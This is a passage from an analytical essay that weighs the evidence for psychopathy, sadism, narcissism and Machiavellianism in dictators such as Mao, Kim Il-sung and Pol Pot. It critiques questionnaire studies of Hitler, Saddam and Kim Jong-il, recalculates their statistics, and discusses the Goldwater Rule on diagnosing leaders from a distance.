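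Li concluded that Mao was incapable of love or friendship. Mirsky points out that one of Mao's poems expresses deep sadness about his second wife, whom the Nationalists had shot in 1930. Teiwes writes that Mao nearly collapsed emotionally in 1971, when Lin Biao, the successor he had chosen after Liu, died in a plane crash while fleeing the country. Before his wife's death, Mao had abandoned her for another woman, and Lin's flight may have hurt his pride more than his affections. Still, Mao had some feelings that Li either missed or left out.

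Evidence from the famine is stronger because it does not depend on Li. In *Mao's Great Famine* (2010), the historian Frank Dikötter used provincial and local party archives to show that officials kept taking grain from villages where people were starving, and that the state kept exporting food. He estimated that at least 45 million people died, including at least two million who were executed, beaten to death or tortured to death by officials or militiamen.

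Dikötter also quotes minutes of a March 1959 meeting at which Mao said it was better to let half the people die so that the other half could eat their fill. The historian Anthony Garnaut replied that Mao was using a metaphor. The leaders were discussing industrial projects, and Mao wanted to cancel about half of them so that the rest would have enough materials. Garnaut's reading fits the surrounding discussion better, so the remark is poor evidence that Mao was willing to let millions starve.

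What Mao knew and when he acted are more revealing. Officials at every level hid the truth from their superiors. When alarming reports reached Zhou Enlai in early 1960, he suggested that they might be exaggerated, and according to Teiwes he apparently did not pass them on to Mao. Provincial leaders also greatly affected the death toll. The provinces of Anhui, Sichuan and Henan accounted for about 58 per cent of the famine deaths, while one county in Shandong recorded none.

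These facts reduce Mao's responsibility only a little. His treatment of Peng had taught officials that they could be punished for bringing bad news. Times Higher Education's *Dark tales of Mao the merciless* adds that he resisted changing course even when reports of famine began to arrive. Teiwes finds that Mao took no decisive action until the autumn of 1960, more than a year after Lushan.

Li claimed that Mao knew millions of people were dying and did not care. He also wrote that Mao gave up meat when he learned of the food shortages. Li admitted that he had thought the problems were temporary. Mirsky finds Li's claim of ignorance puzzling, since Li's own family was going hungry and Mao's secretaries had told him what was happening. Li may have credited Mao with knowledge that Li himself acquired only later.

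None of this suggests that Mao took pleasure in the famine. The deaths embarrassed him and weakened his position, and in 1961 his government began importing grain. His conduct fits a man who cared more about being right than about whether peasants lived.

Mao also said more than once that China could survive the loss of half its population in a nuclear war. Chang and Halliday took these remarks literally. The political scientist Andrew Nathan, reviewing their book in the London Review of Books, objected that Mao, like other politicians, used irony and exaggeration. Mao may also have been bluffing, since the leader of a country without nuclear weapons has good reason to tell its enemies that he does not fear theirs.

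The famine alone is strong evidence of Mao's callousness. The wider diagnosis of psychopathy is contested, because the claim that he had no human attachments rests largely on Li's account.

### The claim that Mao enjoyed torture

Althaus and Baumann state that Mao enjoyed watching torture and imitating what his victims went through. They cite Chang and Halliday's *Mao: The Unknown Story*, which lists 363 named interviewees in 38 countries and also draws on many anonymous ones.

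Chang and Halliday date Mao's taste for violence to early 1927, when peasants in Hunan were beating, humiliating and killing landlords. Mao studied the revolt for the party and wrote a famous report in its favour. In a passage that Jonathan Spence quotes in The New York Review of Books, they say that he discovered in himself a "gut enjoyment, which verged on sadism". They are inferring that he enjoyed the violence. Mao certainly approved of it, but he defended it as a method, arguing that the way to suppress reactionaries was to execute a few in every county.

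Chang and Halliday claim that Mao preferred a slow death for Liu Shaoqi, who died in custody in 1969, to an execution. They write that Mao was kept "fully informed" of Liu's suffering and that somebody photographed the dying man, and they imply that Mao saw the pictures. Nathan traced these assertions to interviews with Liu's widow and with an unnamed member of Lin Biao's family. Chang and Halliday answered that their main source was a written work by the Chinese author Huang Zheng, and that they had relied on each interview for only one point. Nathan did not deny that Liu had suffered and died in prison, but he replied that three of the assertions still rested on interviews alone and that readers could not judge how reliable those interviews were.

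In Bianco's less dramatic account of Liu's death, doctors treated Liu until the party congress of April 1969 so that the campaign would have a living target, and then his medical care stopped. In October guards moved him, bedridden and covered in sores, to a prison in Kaifeng, where he died of pneumonia the following month.

Liu's suffering had a political use until the congress. Afterwards he was helpless, and it is hard to see what Mao gained from neglecting him. This is the strongest reason to suspect that Mao was motivated by more than political calculation. Teiwes also wonders whether some deeper resentment lay behind the ferocity of Liu's treatment. But either spite or indifference would explain the neglect, even if Mao did not enjoy hearing about it.

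Most China scholars criticised Chang and Halliday's book as one-sided, according to the foreword of Marxistarkiv's *Var Mao verkligen ett monster*, the Swedish edition of a 2010 collection of academic responses. Marxistarkiv, a Marxist archive, has a motive to make this claim, but Nathan and Spence, who both thought Mao deserved harsh judgment, also found the book's portrait of him unconvincing. Nathan allowed that some of the book's uncheckable findings might turn out to be true.

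Bianco holds Mao responsible for millions of deaths but knew of no sadistic traits in him like those he saw in Stalin. Buruma notes that Mao ordered torture in 1930 but left others to carry it out. The claim that Mao enjoyed watching torture is unsupported. Whether he was sadistic in some broader way is contested, and the case is weaker than for Stalin.

### The record on Kim Il-sung

Kim's official biographers portrayed him as the commander of a Korean army that liberated the country from Japan. His memoir, *With the Century*, which was produced with the help of professional writers and began to appear in 1992, repeats much of this legend. In *Kim Il Sung: The North Korean Leader* (1988), the political scientist Suh Dae-sook compared the legend with Japanese police files and other outside records. He found that Kim had led guerrillas against the Japanese in the 1930s, but in Manchuria and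 as part of a Chinese communist force.

Andrei Lankov, a Russian historian, later used Soviet embassy papers and interviews with Soviet Koreans who had served in Kim's government before returning to the USSR. Fyodor Tertitskiy drew on Soviet, Chinese, Japanese and Korean material for his biography *Accidental Tyrant* (2025). These sources document Kim's decisions and his dealings with Moscow well but contain very little about how he felt.

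Defectors fill only part of the gap. Most never met Kim. Hwang Jang-yop, the most senior, had worked closely with him for years before fleeing in 1997. Hwang blamed Kim's son, Kim Jong-il, much more than the father for the country's misery. He also had personal reasons for this view, because he had helped create the father's ideology and had fled the son's government.

The best-known psychological study of a Kim, by Frederick Coolidge and Daniel Segal, concerns Kim Jong-il. It cannot be used as evidence about his father, Kim Il-sung, who grew up and came to power in different circumstances.

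### Kim's cult and his purges

In 1946 North Korea's first university was named after Kim Il-sung, who was 34. For his sixtieth birthday in 1972 the state put up a bronze statue of him about 20 metres high in the centre of Pyongyang, and citizens soon had to wear badges with his portrait. Kim had the power to stop these tributes, as a modest man would have done.

Kim Il-sung's personality cult has explanations other than narcissism. It began under Soviet occupation as a copy of Stalin's, and Kim Jong-il expanded it in the 1970s, partly to prove his loyalty and secure the succession. Kim Il-sung was very probably narcissistic, but almost all the evidence is public. Historians have no record of him comparable to that of the Lushan meeting, which shows how Mao reacted to criticism and what his reaction led to.

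Kim's record of deceit is clearer. Soviet documents show that he spent months asking Stalin for permission to invade the South. In January 1950 he told the Soviet ambassador that he could not sleep for thinking about how to unify the country. On 7 June his government publicly proposed nationwide elections, and on 25 June his army attacked. He claimed for the rest of his life that the South had started the war. Many governments lie before an attack, so these lies alone would not prove much about his character.

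Kim's purges are better evidence because they show the same habits at home. In 1953, as the war was ending in stalemate, the police arrested Pak Hon-yong, the foreign minister and leader of the communists from the South. A court sentenced him to death in 1955 as an American spy. The charge was almost certainly false, but it let Kim remove a rival and blame him for the failed war.

Lankov describes a more serious challenge in *Crisis in North Korea* (2005). In August 1956 several senior officials criticised Kim and his cult at a meeting of the Central Committee. Kim's supporters shouted them down and expelled them from their posts. In September a Soviet envoy and a Chinese envoy, Peng Dehuai, arrived in Pyongyang and made Kim reinstate them. Kim gave way, waited until Moscow and Beijing had lost interest, and then destroyed the opposition, so Machiavellianism is well supported.

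Kim's purges are weaker evidence of cruelty. His opponents in 1956 really were trying to weaken or remove him, so fear can explain much of what he did to them. He let many of the Soviet Koreans return to the USSR instead of killing them, probably to avoid offending Moscow. He was also loyal for a long time to the men who had fought beside him in Manchuria, though he dismissed several of them in the late 1960s.

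Kim's rise is also hard to square with theories about ruthless men fighting their way to the top, as Tertitskiy's title suggests. Kim was a captain in the Soviet army in 1945, and the occupation authorities chose him. He had to be ruthless to become independent of them and stay in power, but he got his first chance without having to win a civil war or defeat the kind of rivals Stalin faced.

### Kim's prison camps

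Kang Chol-hwan was nine when the police sent him to the Yodok prison camp in 1977 because of accusations against his grandfather. He spent ten years there and described them in *The Aquariums of Pyongyang*. Ahn Myong-chol, a former prison camp guard who fled in 1994, said that an inscription at his headquarters quoted an order from Kim Il-sung to eliminate the "seed" of class enemies through three generations.

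Historians have no signed original of that order, and Ahn could report only what the camp authorities attributed to Kim. But many other former prisoners have described the punishment of whole families, and the system lasted for decades under a ruler who could have ended it. Self-protection hardly explains keeping a child in a labour camp for ten years from the age of nine, though it might explain why a dictator would lock up a rival's adult sons.

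There is therefore good evidence that Kim was callous towards prisoners, but nobody knows enough about his private relationships, impulses or capacity for remorse to say whether he was a psychopath.

There is no good evidence that Kim was sadistic. No reliable witness describes him watching torture, asking for details of it or joking about victims. Althaus and Baumann include him in their list of clearly malevolent dictators, but they illustrate the traits with stories about Hitler, Stalin and Mao. North Korea's record is so closed that the lack of such stories about Kim does not settle whether he was sadistic.

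### Pol Pot's good manners

Pol Pot ruled Cambodia from 1975 to 1979, when about a fifth of its people died of execution, overwork, hunger or disease. People who had known him described him to the historian David Chandler as gentle and courteous, and former pupils remembered a soft-spoken teacher who loved French poetry (*Brother Number One*, 1992). The journalist Philip Short heard similar accounts for his biography *Pol Pot* (2004). Ieng Sary, Pol Pot's former foreign minister, told Short that Pol Pot's face stayed smooth even when he was very angry, and that he would smile at people whom guards then took away and killed. Ieng Sary wanted to escape blame for the killings, but his description matches that of people who had no such motive.

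Pleasant manners are compatible with both psychopathy and fanatical belief. Interrogators at S-21, a secret prison in Phnom Penh, tortured thousands of members of Pol Pot's own movement, and the prison sent confessions to the party's leaders. In 1997 Pol Pot told the journalist Nate Thayer that his conscience was clear. His callousness and secrecy are well supported, but narcissism is doubtful, since he concealed his identity from most Cambodians and had barely begun to build a personality cult when he lost power. There is no good evidence that he enjoyed cruelty. If his fellow teachers had rated him on a personality questionnaire in 1960, they would probably have given him low scores on all four traits.

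## Dictators rated on standard personality questionnaires

People have filled in standard personality questionnaires about Hitler, Saddam Hussein and Kim Jong-il. Researchers have also collected ratings of three larger groups that include elected leaders, which help show which traits are unusual in a dictator and which are common in politicians.

| Leaders | Raters | Questionnaire | Main result |
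| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Adolf Hitler | 5 historians | 225 items on psychiatric disorders | T scores: sadistic 76, narcissistic 77, antisocial 78, paranoid 78 |
| Saddam Hussein | 11 Iraqis who had known him | The same 225 items | Sadistic 81, narcissistic 74, antisocial 77, paranoid 79 |
| Kim Jong-il | 1 South Korean psychiatrist | The same 225 items | Sadistic 81, narcissistic 76, antisocial 74, paranoid 78 |
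| 13 leaders in three Cold War crises | 149 experts | 33 items on psychopathy | Higher scorers averaged about 2 to 3 out of 4 on their most pronounced traits |
| 14 elected "strongmen" and 143 other candidates | About 6 scholars per candidate | 2 items for each Dark Triad trait | Psychopathy 3.05 for strongmen and 2.15 for the others, from 0 to 4 |
| 42 American presidents | 121 experts | 240 items on general personality | Historians rated the bolder presidents more highly |

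Stalin, Mao and Kim Il-sung are missing from the studies of single rulers. None of the six studies measured all four dark traits.

### Five historians on Hitler

Coolidge and colleagues wrote to 19 academics who had studied Hitler for at least ten years and had published on him. Eight replied and five took part. Of the three who refused, one questioned the value of the study, one was losing interest in Hitler, and one felt he was guessing at too many of the answers.

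The five historians completed the Coolidge Axis II Inventory, rating each item on a four-point scale from "strongly false" to "strongly true". The inventory has scales for 14 personality disorders, including the abandoned diagnosis of sadistic personality disorder, and 24 others for matters such as anxiety, memory and anger. It has no scale for Machiavellianism, and the scale closest to psychopathy is the antisocial one.

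The historian's complaint about guessing was reasonable, because some questions concern things that hardly any document could settle. For example, two of the five participants suspected that Hitler wanted to be a woman.

Coolidge and colleagues asked the historians to describe Hitler between the ages of 18 and 43, before he became chancellor. They wanted to exclude the effects of dictatorship and of the drugs he may have taken later. This was sensible, but they concede that separating the earlier Hitler from the later one was probably impossible, since every historian knew what he went on to do.

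The historians' average scores put Hitler above the clinical threshold of 70 on the paranoid, antisocial, narcissistic and sadistic scales. Individual scores ranged from 67 to 86 for narcissism, with two of the five historians rating him below the threshold, and from 68 to 83 for sadism, with one rating him below it. The five were not a random sample of Hitler scholars, since 14 of the 19 did not take part, and scholars who distrust psychological questionnaires may have been the least willing to complete one. If the sample had been random, the average sadism score from all such scholars would probably lie between about 68.5 and 83.5.

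Coolidge and colleagues measured agreement by correlating the scores of each pair of historians across the scales. A high correlation means that the two historians thought the same problems were the most and least pronounced in Hitler.

The median correlation between the historians' ratings was 0.72 over all 38 scales but only 0.55 over the 14 personality disorders. The lower figure is more relevant to the dark traits, because agreement is easier when the scales include things like memory problems, which none of the historians thought Hitler had. One historian's personality-disorder scores correlated at only 0.11 to 0.18 with those of three colleagues. Another scored Hitler highest on the schizoid scale, which describes cold and solitary people, giving him 85, while a colleague gave him 54.

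Coolidge and colleagues had expected a diagnosis of paranoid schizophrenia, and they took Hitler's average of 69 on the schizophrenia scale, with individual scores from 54 to 77, as support. But his highest average among the psychiatric conditions outside the personality disorders was 76, for post-traumatic stress disorder. They connect that score with the gas attack that hospitalized him in 1918, although they acknowledge that the scale may simply measure general maladjustment. (They place the attack on the Russian front, but Hitler served in the west and the gas temporarily blinded him in Belgium.) If the trauma scale mostly measures maladjustment, the schizophrenia scale may too, and that reading fits better with Redlich's conclusion that most of Hitler's personality functioned adequately.

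### Saddam Hussein and Kim Jong-il

For their study of Saddam, Coolidge and his colleague Daniel Segal found 11 former Iraqi nationals who had known him for a median of 24 years. These raters knew Saddam personally, while the Hitler historians had depended on archives and memoirs, but some may have had personal reasons to hate him. The average correlation between their personality-disorder scores was 0.57, so they agreed about Saddam hardly more than the historians agreed about Hitler.

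Only one person rated Kim Jong-il. Coolidge and Segal (2009), in *Is Kim Jong-il like Saddam Hussein and Adolf Hitler?*, describe the rater as a South Korean psychiatrist who had published on the political psychology of both Koreas. A geneticist Coolidge knew recommended him, and Coolidge and Segal offered him anonymity and $100. Agreement between raters cannot be calculated with only one rater, and Coolidge and Segal acknowledge that they do not know how biased he was. He used the English version of a questionnaire whose norms came from Americans.

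The same six scales came out highest for all three men.

| Scale | Hitler | Saddam Hussein | Kim Jong-il |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sadistic | 75.9 (4th) | 81.0 (1st) | 81.1 (1st) |
| Paranoid | 78.4 (1st) | 79.3 (2nd) | 77.8 (2nd) |
| Antisocial | 77.8 (2nd) | 77.4 (3rd) | 74.1 (6th) |
| Narcissistic | 76.9 (3rd) | 74.2 (4th) | 76.0 (3rd) |
| Schizoid (cold, solitary) | 67.4 (5th) | 72.6 (5th) | 75.0 (4th) |
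| Schizotypal (odd beliefs and behaviour) | 67.2 (6th) | 70.7 (6th) | 74.2 (5th) |
| Average of all 14 scales | 65.2 | 69.4 | 67.7 |

There are 3,003 ways to choose six scales from 14, so three identical sets are very unlikely to be due to chance. Either the three men had a good deal in common, or their raters had the same idea of what a dictator is like. To tell which, Coolidge and Segal would need to have leaders who were not dictators, and dictators with milder reputations, rated on the same questionnaire.

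The averages in the bottom row also suggest that the raters tended to give these men high scores for almost everything. The Iraqis gave Saddam 67.5 on the dependent scale, which describes submissive people who need others to make their decisions. That score is odd for a man who ruled Iraq for 24 years and killed people he suspected of challenging him. His lowest score on the 14 scales was 59.4, nearly one standard deviation above normal.

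One way to allow for this tendency is to compare each man's sadism score with his own average. Saddam's is about 12 points above his average, Kim's 13 and Hitler's 11, whereas their scores are 26 to 31 points above the normal average of 50. This correction probably goes too far, because people with one personality disorder often have others. Even with it, sadism stands out in all three profiles.

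The scores for psychotic thinking are harder to accept. Saddam scored 89.9, about four standard deviations above normal, although Jerrold Post, who had profiled him for years, said he was not psychotic. The scale covers extreme suspicion as well as hallucinations and delusions, and many people really were plotting against Saddam. Coolidge and Segal recognise that schizophrenia usually disables people. They point out that Charles Manson and Jim Jones, who in their view had it, still had great influence over their followers, but neither man had to run an army and a civil service for decades.

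### Two sets of correlations for Kim

Coolidge and Segal report in their abstract that Kim's profile correlated at 0.76 with Hitler's and at 0.76 with Saddam's, based on all 14 personality disorders. Scientific American's *The Psychology of Dictatorship* gives correlations of 0.67 with Saddam and 0.20 with Hitler. These figures come from the same paper but use only the six highest disorders, a restriction the article does not mention.

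All four figures are rank correlations, which compare the order of the scores and ignore their size. If n is the number of scales and D is the sum of the squared differences in rank, the correlation is

ρ = 1 − 6D / (n(n² − 1))

On the top six scales, Kim's ranks differ from Saddam's by 0, 0, 3, 1, 1 and 1. The squares of these differences add up to 12, so ρ = 1 − 72/210, or about 0.66. Kim's ranks differ from Hitler's by 3, 1, 4, 0, 1 and 1, and the squares add up to 28, so ρ is 0.20. Over all 14 scales, the squares add up to 105.5 for both comparisons, so ρ is about 0.77 for each. These results match the published figures to within 0.01.

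The 14-scale figures measure resemblance better. The clearest similarity between the three men is that they all score higher on the same six scales than on the other eight, and a calculation that drops those eight cannot detect this. The order within the six also depends on tiny differences, since Kim's schizoid, schizotypal and antisocial scores lie within 0.9 of a point of each other. If the psychiatrist's answers had given Kim one more point on the antisocial scale, that scale would have moved from sixth to fourth, and his correlation with Hitler would have risen from 0.20 to 0.60.

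With only six scales, a rank correlation has to reach about 0.89 to be statistically significant at the usual 5 per cent level. The figures are too uncertain to support Coolidge and Segal's conclusion that Kim was far more like Saddam than like Hitler in these six disorders.

Even the correlation of 0.76 shows only that the three profiles have a similar shape. The evidence that the rulers were abnormal comes from their T scores.

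### Leaders in three Cold War crises

In *Nuclear psychopathy?*, Smith, Graña and colleagues (2025) asked 149 experts to rate 13 leaders central to the Suez Crisis of 1956, the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962 or the Yom Kippur War of 1973. They adapted the Comprehensive Assessment of Psychopathic Personality, a 33-item inventory that people without clinical training can use and that does not provide a diagnosis.

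The higher-scoring leaders came from different political systems. They stood out for dominance, self-importance and behaviour classed in the inventory under recklessness and unreliability. On a scale from 1 to 4, they averaged between about 2.04 and 3.00 on these dimensions. The middle of the scale is 2.5, so even some of the more pronounced results were fairly moderate.

The inventory's separate dimensions for emotion and attachment would be more informative about cruelty, because they cover remorse and empathy. Most heads of government are domineering, and many are self-important, without being callous.

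The design makes it hard to compare individual leaders. The 149 experts supplied 155 ratings, so almost all of them rated only one leader. If specialists on a Soviet leader rated more harshly than specialists on an American president, the Soviet leader would score as more psychopathic even if the two men were equally so.

Smith, Graña and colleagues report strong reliability, but for the experts' average ratings. Averaging cancels out much of the disagreement between individuals. If single raters have a reliability of r, the average of k raters has a reliability of

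kr / (1 + (k − 1)r)

Each leader in the study had about 12 raters. If a single rater's reliability were only 0.30, the average of 12 ratings would have a reliability of 3.6/4.3, or 0.84. The average can therefore be highly reliable even when the experts disagree a good deal. It is still considerably better than one psychiatrist's opinion of Kim Jong-il, which had no other ratings to offset its errors.

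### How far elected strongmen differ from other candidates

Taylor cited a survey about election candidates, reported in *The peculiar personality of strongmen* (Nai and Toros, 2020), as evidence that dark personalities gain power. After each election, scholars of that country's politics rated the candidates on two items for each Dark Triad trait, such as whether a candidate "tends to be callous or insensitive". About a fifth of the scholars invited took part.

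Nai and Toros chose 14 candidates whom observers often describe as autocrats, including Vladimir Putin, Donald Trump, Recep Tayyip Erdoğan, Viktor Orbán and Rodrigo Duterte. All were right-wing and had won national power. The survey covered only countries with competitive elections, so it left out the rulers of China and North Korea.

The strongmen averaged 3.05 for psychopathy, compared with 2.15 for the other 143 candidates. Nai and Toros reported this gap as 0.67 standard deviations (Cohen's d), but they calculated it with a shortcut that works only when the two groups are about the same size.

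The correct value follows from the t statistic that they also reported. If M₁ and M₂ are the two averages, s is the standard deviation of the scores within the groups, and n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of people in them, then

d = (M₁ − M₂) / s

t = (M₁ − M₂) / (s√(1/n₁ + 1/n₂))

so that

d = t√(1/n₁ + 1/n₂)

For psychopathy t was 4.20, ignoring the sign. With groups of 14 and 143,

d = 4.20 × √(1/14 + 1/143) = 4.20 × 0.280 = 1.18

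Nai and Toros used d = 2t/√155 instead, where 155 is the number of candidates minus two. That formula gives 0.67, just over half the correct figure. The same correction applies to the other two traits and to the comparison with the 59 right-wing candidates who were not strongmen.

| Trait | Strongmen | All others | Published d | Corrected d | Right-wing others | Corrected d, right-wing others |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
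| Psychopathy | 3.05 | 2.15 | 0.67 | 1.18 | 2.55 | 0.75 |
| Narcissism | 3.39 | 2.77 | 0.58 | 1.01 | 2.99 | 0.73 |
| Machiavellianism | 2.83 | 2.18 | 0.51 | 0.88 | 2.45 | 0.58 |

If the scores follow a bell curve, a d of 1.18 means the average strongman scored higher for psychopathy than about 88 per cent of the other candidates, compared with 75 per cent using the published figure.

Nai and Toros list 0.13 as the standard deviation of the strongmen's psychopathy scores and 0.07 as that of the others'. These must be standard errors, which measure the uncertainty of an average, because otherwise the gap between the groups would be about 12 standard deviations. As a rough check, converting them gives a standard deviation of about 0.8 and a d of about 1.1, which is close to the corrected value after allowing for rounding.

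The corrected gap is large, but personality may not account for all of it. The strongmen had all won power, whereas the other group included losing candidates. The scholars placed themselves slightly left of centre on average (4.39 on a ten-point scale) and may have judged right-wing politicians more harshly. Comparing the strongmen only with other right-wing candidates, which is probably fairer, reduces the psychopathy gap from 0.90 to 0.50 of a point, an effect size (d) of 0.75.

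Nai and Toros also found that a single dimension accounted for 52.6 per cent of the variation in all eight traits they measured, with the three dark traits at one end and agreeableness, conscientiousness and emotional stability at the other. The traits may really overlap, or many of the scholars may have had a generally good or bad opinion of a candidate and answered the individual questions to match. The Iraqis who called Saddam dependent may have done much the same.

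Narcissism did not sharply separate the strongmen from ordinary candidates, who averaged above the midpoint of 2 on every dark trait and highest on narcissism. Emmanuel Macron, whom Nai and Toros did not count as a strongman, scored above 3.5 on narcissism, as did Putin. A high narcissism score is therefore poor evidence that a politician will rule as a dictator.

### Boldness in American presidents

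Boldness can raise a leader's psychopathy score without making him cruel. In *Fearless Dominance and the U.S. Presidency*, Lilienfeld, Waldman and colleagues (2012) studied the 42 presidents from George Washington to George W. Bush. They used personality ratings from 121 biographers, journalists and scholars, who described the presidents as they were before taking office. Each president had about four raters on average, with a range from none to 13.

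The experts had completed a 240-item questionnaire on five broad traits: neuroticism, extraversion, openness, agreeableness and conscientiousness. Lilienfeld and colleagues used formulas from earlier research to convert the answers into estimates of two dimensions of psychopathy, which the experts had not rated directly.

"Fearless Dominance", or boldness, combines charm, social dominance, physical courage and freedom from anxiety. "Impulsive Antisociality" includes self-centredness, manipulation, poor self-control and a tendency to blame others. The formulas accounted for 68 to 79 per cent of the variation in these dimensions in the original research, so the presidents' scores are approximations.

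Lilienfeld and colleagues then compared the estimates with surveys in which largely separate groups of historians had judged the presidents' performance. Bolder presidents had better ratings for overall performance, leadership, persuasion, crisis management and relations with Congress. Most of these links remained when the researchers allowed for the presidents' intelligence, need for power and general personality traits.

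Impulsive Antisociality was not generally related to rated performance. Presidents who scored high on it were more likely to face impeachment resolutions in Congress and to tolerate unethical behaviour by their subordinates.

Admiration may explain part of the result for boldness, because an expert who thinks highly of a president may describe him as both brave and effective. Lilienfeld and colleagues tried to address this by also using measures that depend less on opinion, and found, for example, that bolder presidents started more new projects. This suggests that boldness is connected with how presidents govern as well as with their reputations, though it does not show that the projects were good.

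Theodore Roosevelt had the highest boldness score. One of the researchers, interviewed for Scientific American's *Seeking a Chief Exec with the Right Stuff?*, refused to call such a man a partial psychopath because, in his view, a typical psychopath is also self-centred and has poor impulse control. Scientific American's *Would You Vote for a Psychopath?* instead treats the difference between a murderer and a president with psychopathic traits as one of degree and context.

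If psychopathy requires the whole combination of traits, a high score for boldness alone is little help in judging whether a ruler is dangerous. If psychopathy is instead a matter of degree, a very bold president has a milder version of something the dictator has. The presidents' results favour the first view, since boldness and antisociality were associated with such different records in office.

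In 1936, Hitler boldly sent troops into the demilitarised Rhineland when his army was too weak to fight France. A questionnaire that counts boldness towards psychopathy would raise his score for this, although the same risk-taking might have earned a democratic leader praise. To judge whether a dictator was psychopathic in a way that would make him cruel, researchers need a separate score for callousness and lack of remorse, like the one Hare and colleagues had for Pinochet's officers.

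The presidents study used mostly different people to judge character and performance, which was its best feature. None of the studies of single dictators did this.

### Where the research has been done

Like the presidents study, half of the 40 studies of dark traits in politicians that Smith and colleagues reviewed in 2025 were about the United States. Twelve covered figures from more than one country, and a quarter measured narcissism alone. Politicians themselves took part in only seven of the 40.

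Smith and colleagues included "dictator" among their search terms, so their choice of terms probably doesn't explain the lack of studies of dictators. They excluded books, book chapters and anything not written in English, so the review may have missed work by Russian, Chinese or Korean researchers on their own countries' rulers. But Smith and colleagues point out that non-democratic governments may restrict academic freedom, which would make such work hardest to do in the countries where dictators still rule.

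## Whether rulers can be diagnosed from a distance

Nobody who scored Hitler, Saddam Hussein or Kim Jong-il on a questionnaire had examined him. Since 1973 the American Psychiatric Association (APA) has told its members that it is unethical to give a professional opinion about a public figure they have not examined. Sceptics of the dictator studies also raise several objections unrelated to professional ethics, some of which are harder to answer.

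### The Goldwater Rule

In 1964 the magazine *Fact* asked 12,356 American psychiatrists whether Barry Goldwater, the Republican candidate for president, was psychologically fit for the job. According to Healio's *APA reaffirms ethics of Goldwater Rule* (2017), 2,417 replied and 1,189 of them called him unfit. Another 657 thought him fit, and 571 said they did not know enough to judge. Goldwater sued the magazine and won damages. In 1973 the American Psychiatric Association (APA) adopted the Goldwater Rule. Under it, psychiatrists may explain psychiatric matters to the public in general terms, but may offer an opinion on a particular public figure only after examining the person and getting permission to speak.

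*Interpreting the Goldwater Rule* (Martin-Joy, 2017) traces the APA's ethical argument through its published opinions. The argument is that a careless label can damage someone who never agreed to an assessment, and can make patients doubt that psychiatrists diagnose carefully and keep what they learn confidential. The scientific argument is that a psychiatrist who knows a politician only from the news lacks the information an interview would provide.

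But the APA allows psychiatrists to give opinions without an interview in some settings. Its ethics committee has approved of psychiatrists testifying about a defendant's competence from medical records alone, or telling an insurer whether a suicide resulted from illness. The committee presumably thinks such opinions have some value. A sceptic can answer that these files usually contain notes by doctors who did examine the person, whereas a biographer of Stalin has to rely on orders, letters and the memoirs of people with grudges.

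Lilienfeld, Miller and Lynam (2017) argued in *The Goldwater Rule* that the rule rests on "dubious scientific assumptions". According to Emory University (2017), they reviewed the research and found that direct examination is often unnecessary if the assessor has other good information, such as interviews with family and friends. Their argument is especially strong for psychopathy and Machiavellianism, because people with those traits are likely to lie in an interview. Assessors who use the Psychopathy Checklist read a person's files partly for that reason.

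Examining someone in person does not guarantee agreement either. The psychologist Gustave Gilbert and the psychiatrist Douglas Kelley both spent many hours with Hermann Göring in his cell at Nuremberg. Gilbert concluded that Göring was a psychopath, while Kelley thought he was sane and believed that men like him held powerful positions in every country.

### Dead rulers and dangerous ones

An APA task force decided in 1976 that studies of dead people raise no serious ethical problem, unless the person died recently and relatives might suffer. The Goldwater Rule therefore does not prevent psychiatrists from rating Hitler, Stalin or Mao today. Martin-Joy notes that APA guidance allowed diagnoses of dead people in some scholarly work in 2015, but that the APA's ethics committee advised against them in 2017. The Goldwater Rule does not bind psychologists or historians, as an adviser to the committee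 confirmed in *Psychoanalytic Association Clarifies Position on Goldwater Rule Equivalent* (Psychiatric News, 2017).

Living dictators are a harder case. Jerrold Post faced an ethics complaint after presenting his profile of Saddam Hussein to a committee of the House of Representatives. By his own account, the APA investigated and cleared him. He pointed out that the same ethical code encourages psychiatrists to advise the government and educate the public, and he called the Goldwater Rule "a masterpiece of internal contradiction". Others have since argued that the rule stops psychiatrists from warning the public about dangerous politicians, according to Psychiatric News' *As Another Election Looms, the Goldwater Rule Remains Relevant as Ever*.

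Supporters of profiling can also point to the Camp David talks. In *Leadership Analysis and Political Psychology in the 21st Century*, Dekleva credits the CIA's profiles of Menachem Begin of Israel and Anwar Sadat of Egypt with helping President Carter broker peace between them. But Carter also negotiated with both men in person for nearly two weeks, so it is hard to know how much the profiles added.

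A ruler's dangerousness is a good reason to profile him, but it does not make the profile more accurate, and it could make a mistake more harmful. A government that wrongly concludes a hostile ruler is too deluded to be deterred may start a war it could have avoided. The case for an exemption therefore depends on whether profiles work, which nobody has rigorously tested.

### Reading the character from the crimes

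Historians who call Hitler sadistic because of the Holocaust cannot use his sadism to explain it without arguing in a circle.

John Mayer's "dangerous leader disorder" of 1993 makes this problem unusually easy to see. Coolidge and colleagues list its criteria under three headings.

- Indifference: murdering rivals, relatives or citizens, and committing genocide.
- Intolerance: censoring the press, running a secret police and condoning torture.
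- Grandiosity: claiming to unite a people, building up and overestimating the army, identifying with a religion or nation, and promoting a grand plan.

Even the democratic leaders in Mayer's comparison had a grand plan. Mayer wanted objective criteria that would help other countries agree on which leaders to isolate. Although his list cannot explain why a ruler murdered his rivals, it could work for that purpose, because a ruler who has already done so is dangerous whatever his personality.

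The questionnaire that the five historians completed about Hitler has no item on genocide, so the circular reasoning is less obvious. But Coolidge and colleagues predicted high antisocial and sadistic scores because of Hitler's "callous disregard for human life", which people know about mainly from what he did in power. The highest of the historians' 38 average scores was 81, for dangerousness.

Coolidge and colleagues tried to avoid hindsight by asking the historians to describe Hitler only up to 1933, but doubted that anyone could do it. Baruch Fischhoff's experiments (1975) support their doubt. He gave people an account of a little-known nineteenth-century war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal and told some of them how it had ended. They judged that ending more likely than people who did not know it did, even when Fischhoff asked them to answer as if they did not know it. The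 historians had a harder task because they had spent at least ten years studying Hitler, including what he did after 1933.

Biographers can still legitimately infer a ruler's character from his conduct, provided that they do not then use that character to explain the same conduct. In August 1932 a court sentenced five stormtroopers to death for beating a communist labourer to death in his home in the village of Potempa. Hitler sent them a public telegram calling them his comrades and promising them his loyalty. A biographer can treat the telegram as evidence of callousness and then use that callousness to help explain the killing of disabled patients seven years later. The argument is not circular, because the telegram preceded the killings and Hitler wrote it before he had the powers of a dictator.

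As another check, Coolidge and colleagues suggest having Nazi sympathisers and Holocaust deniers complete the questionnaire. If people who admire Hitler also gave him high scores for sadism or paranoia, moral disapproval could not explain those scores. Low scores would be much harder to interpret, since admirers have their own motive to misjudge him.

### Historians who read the same books

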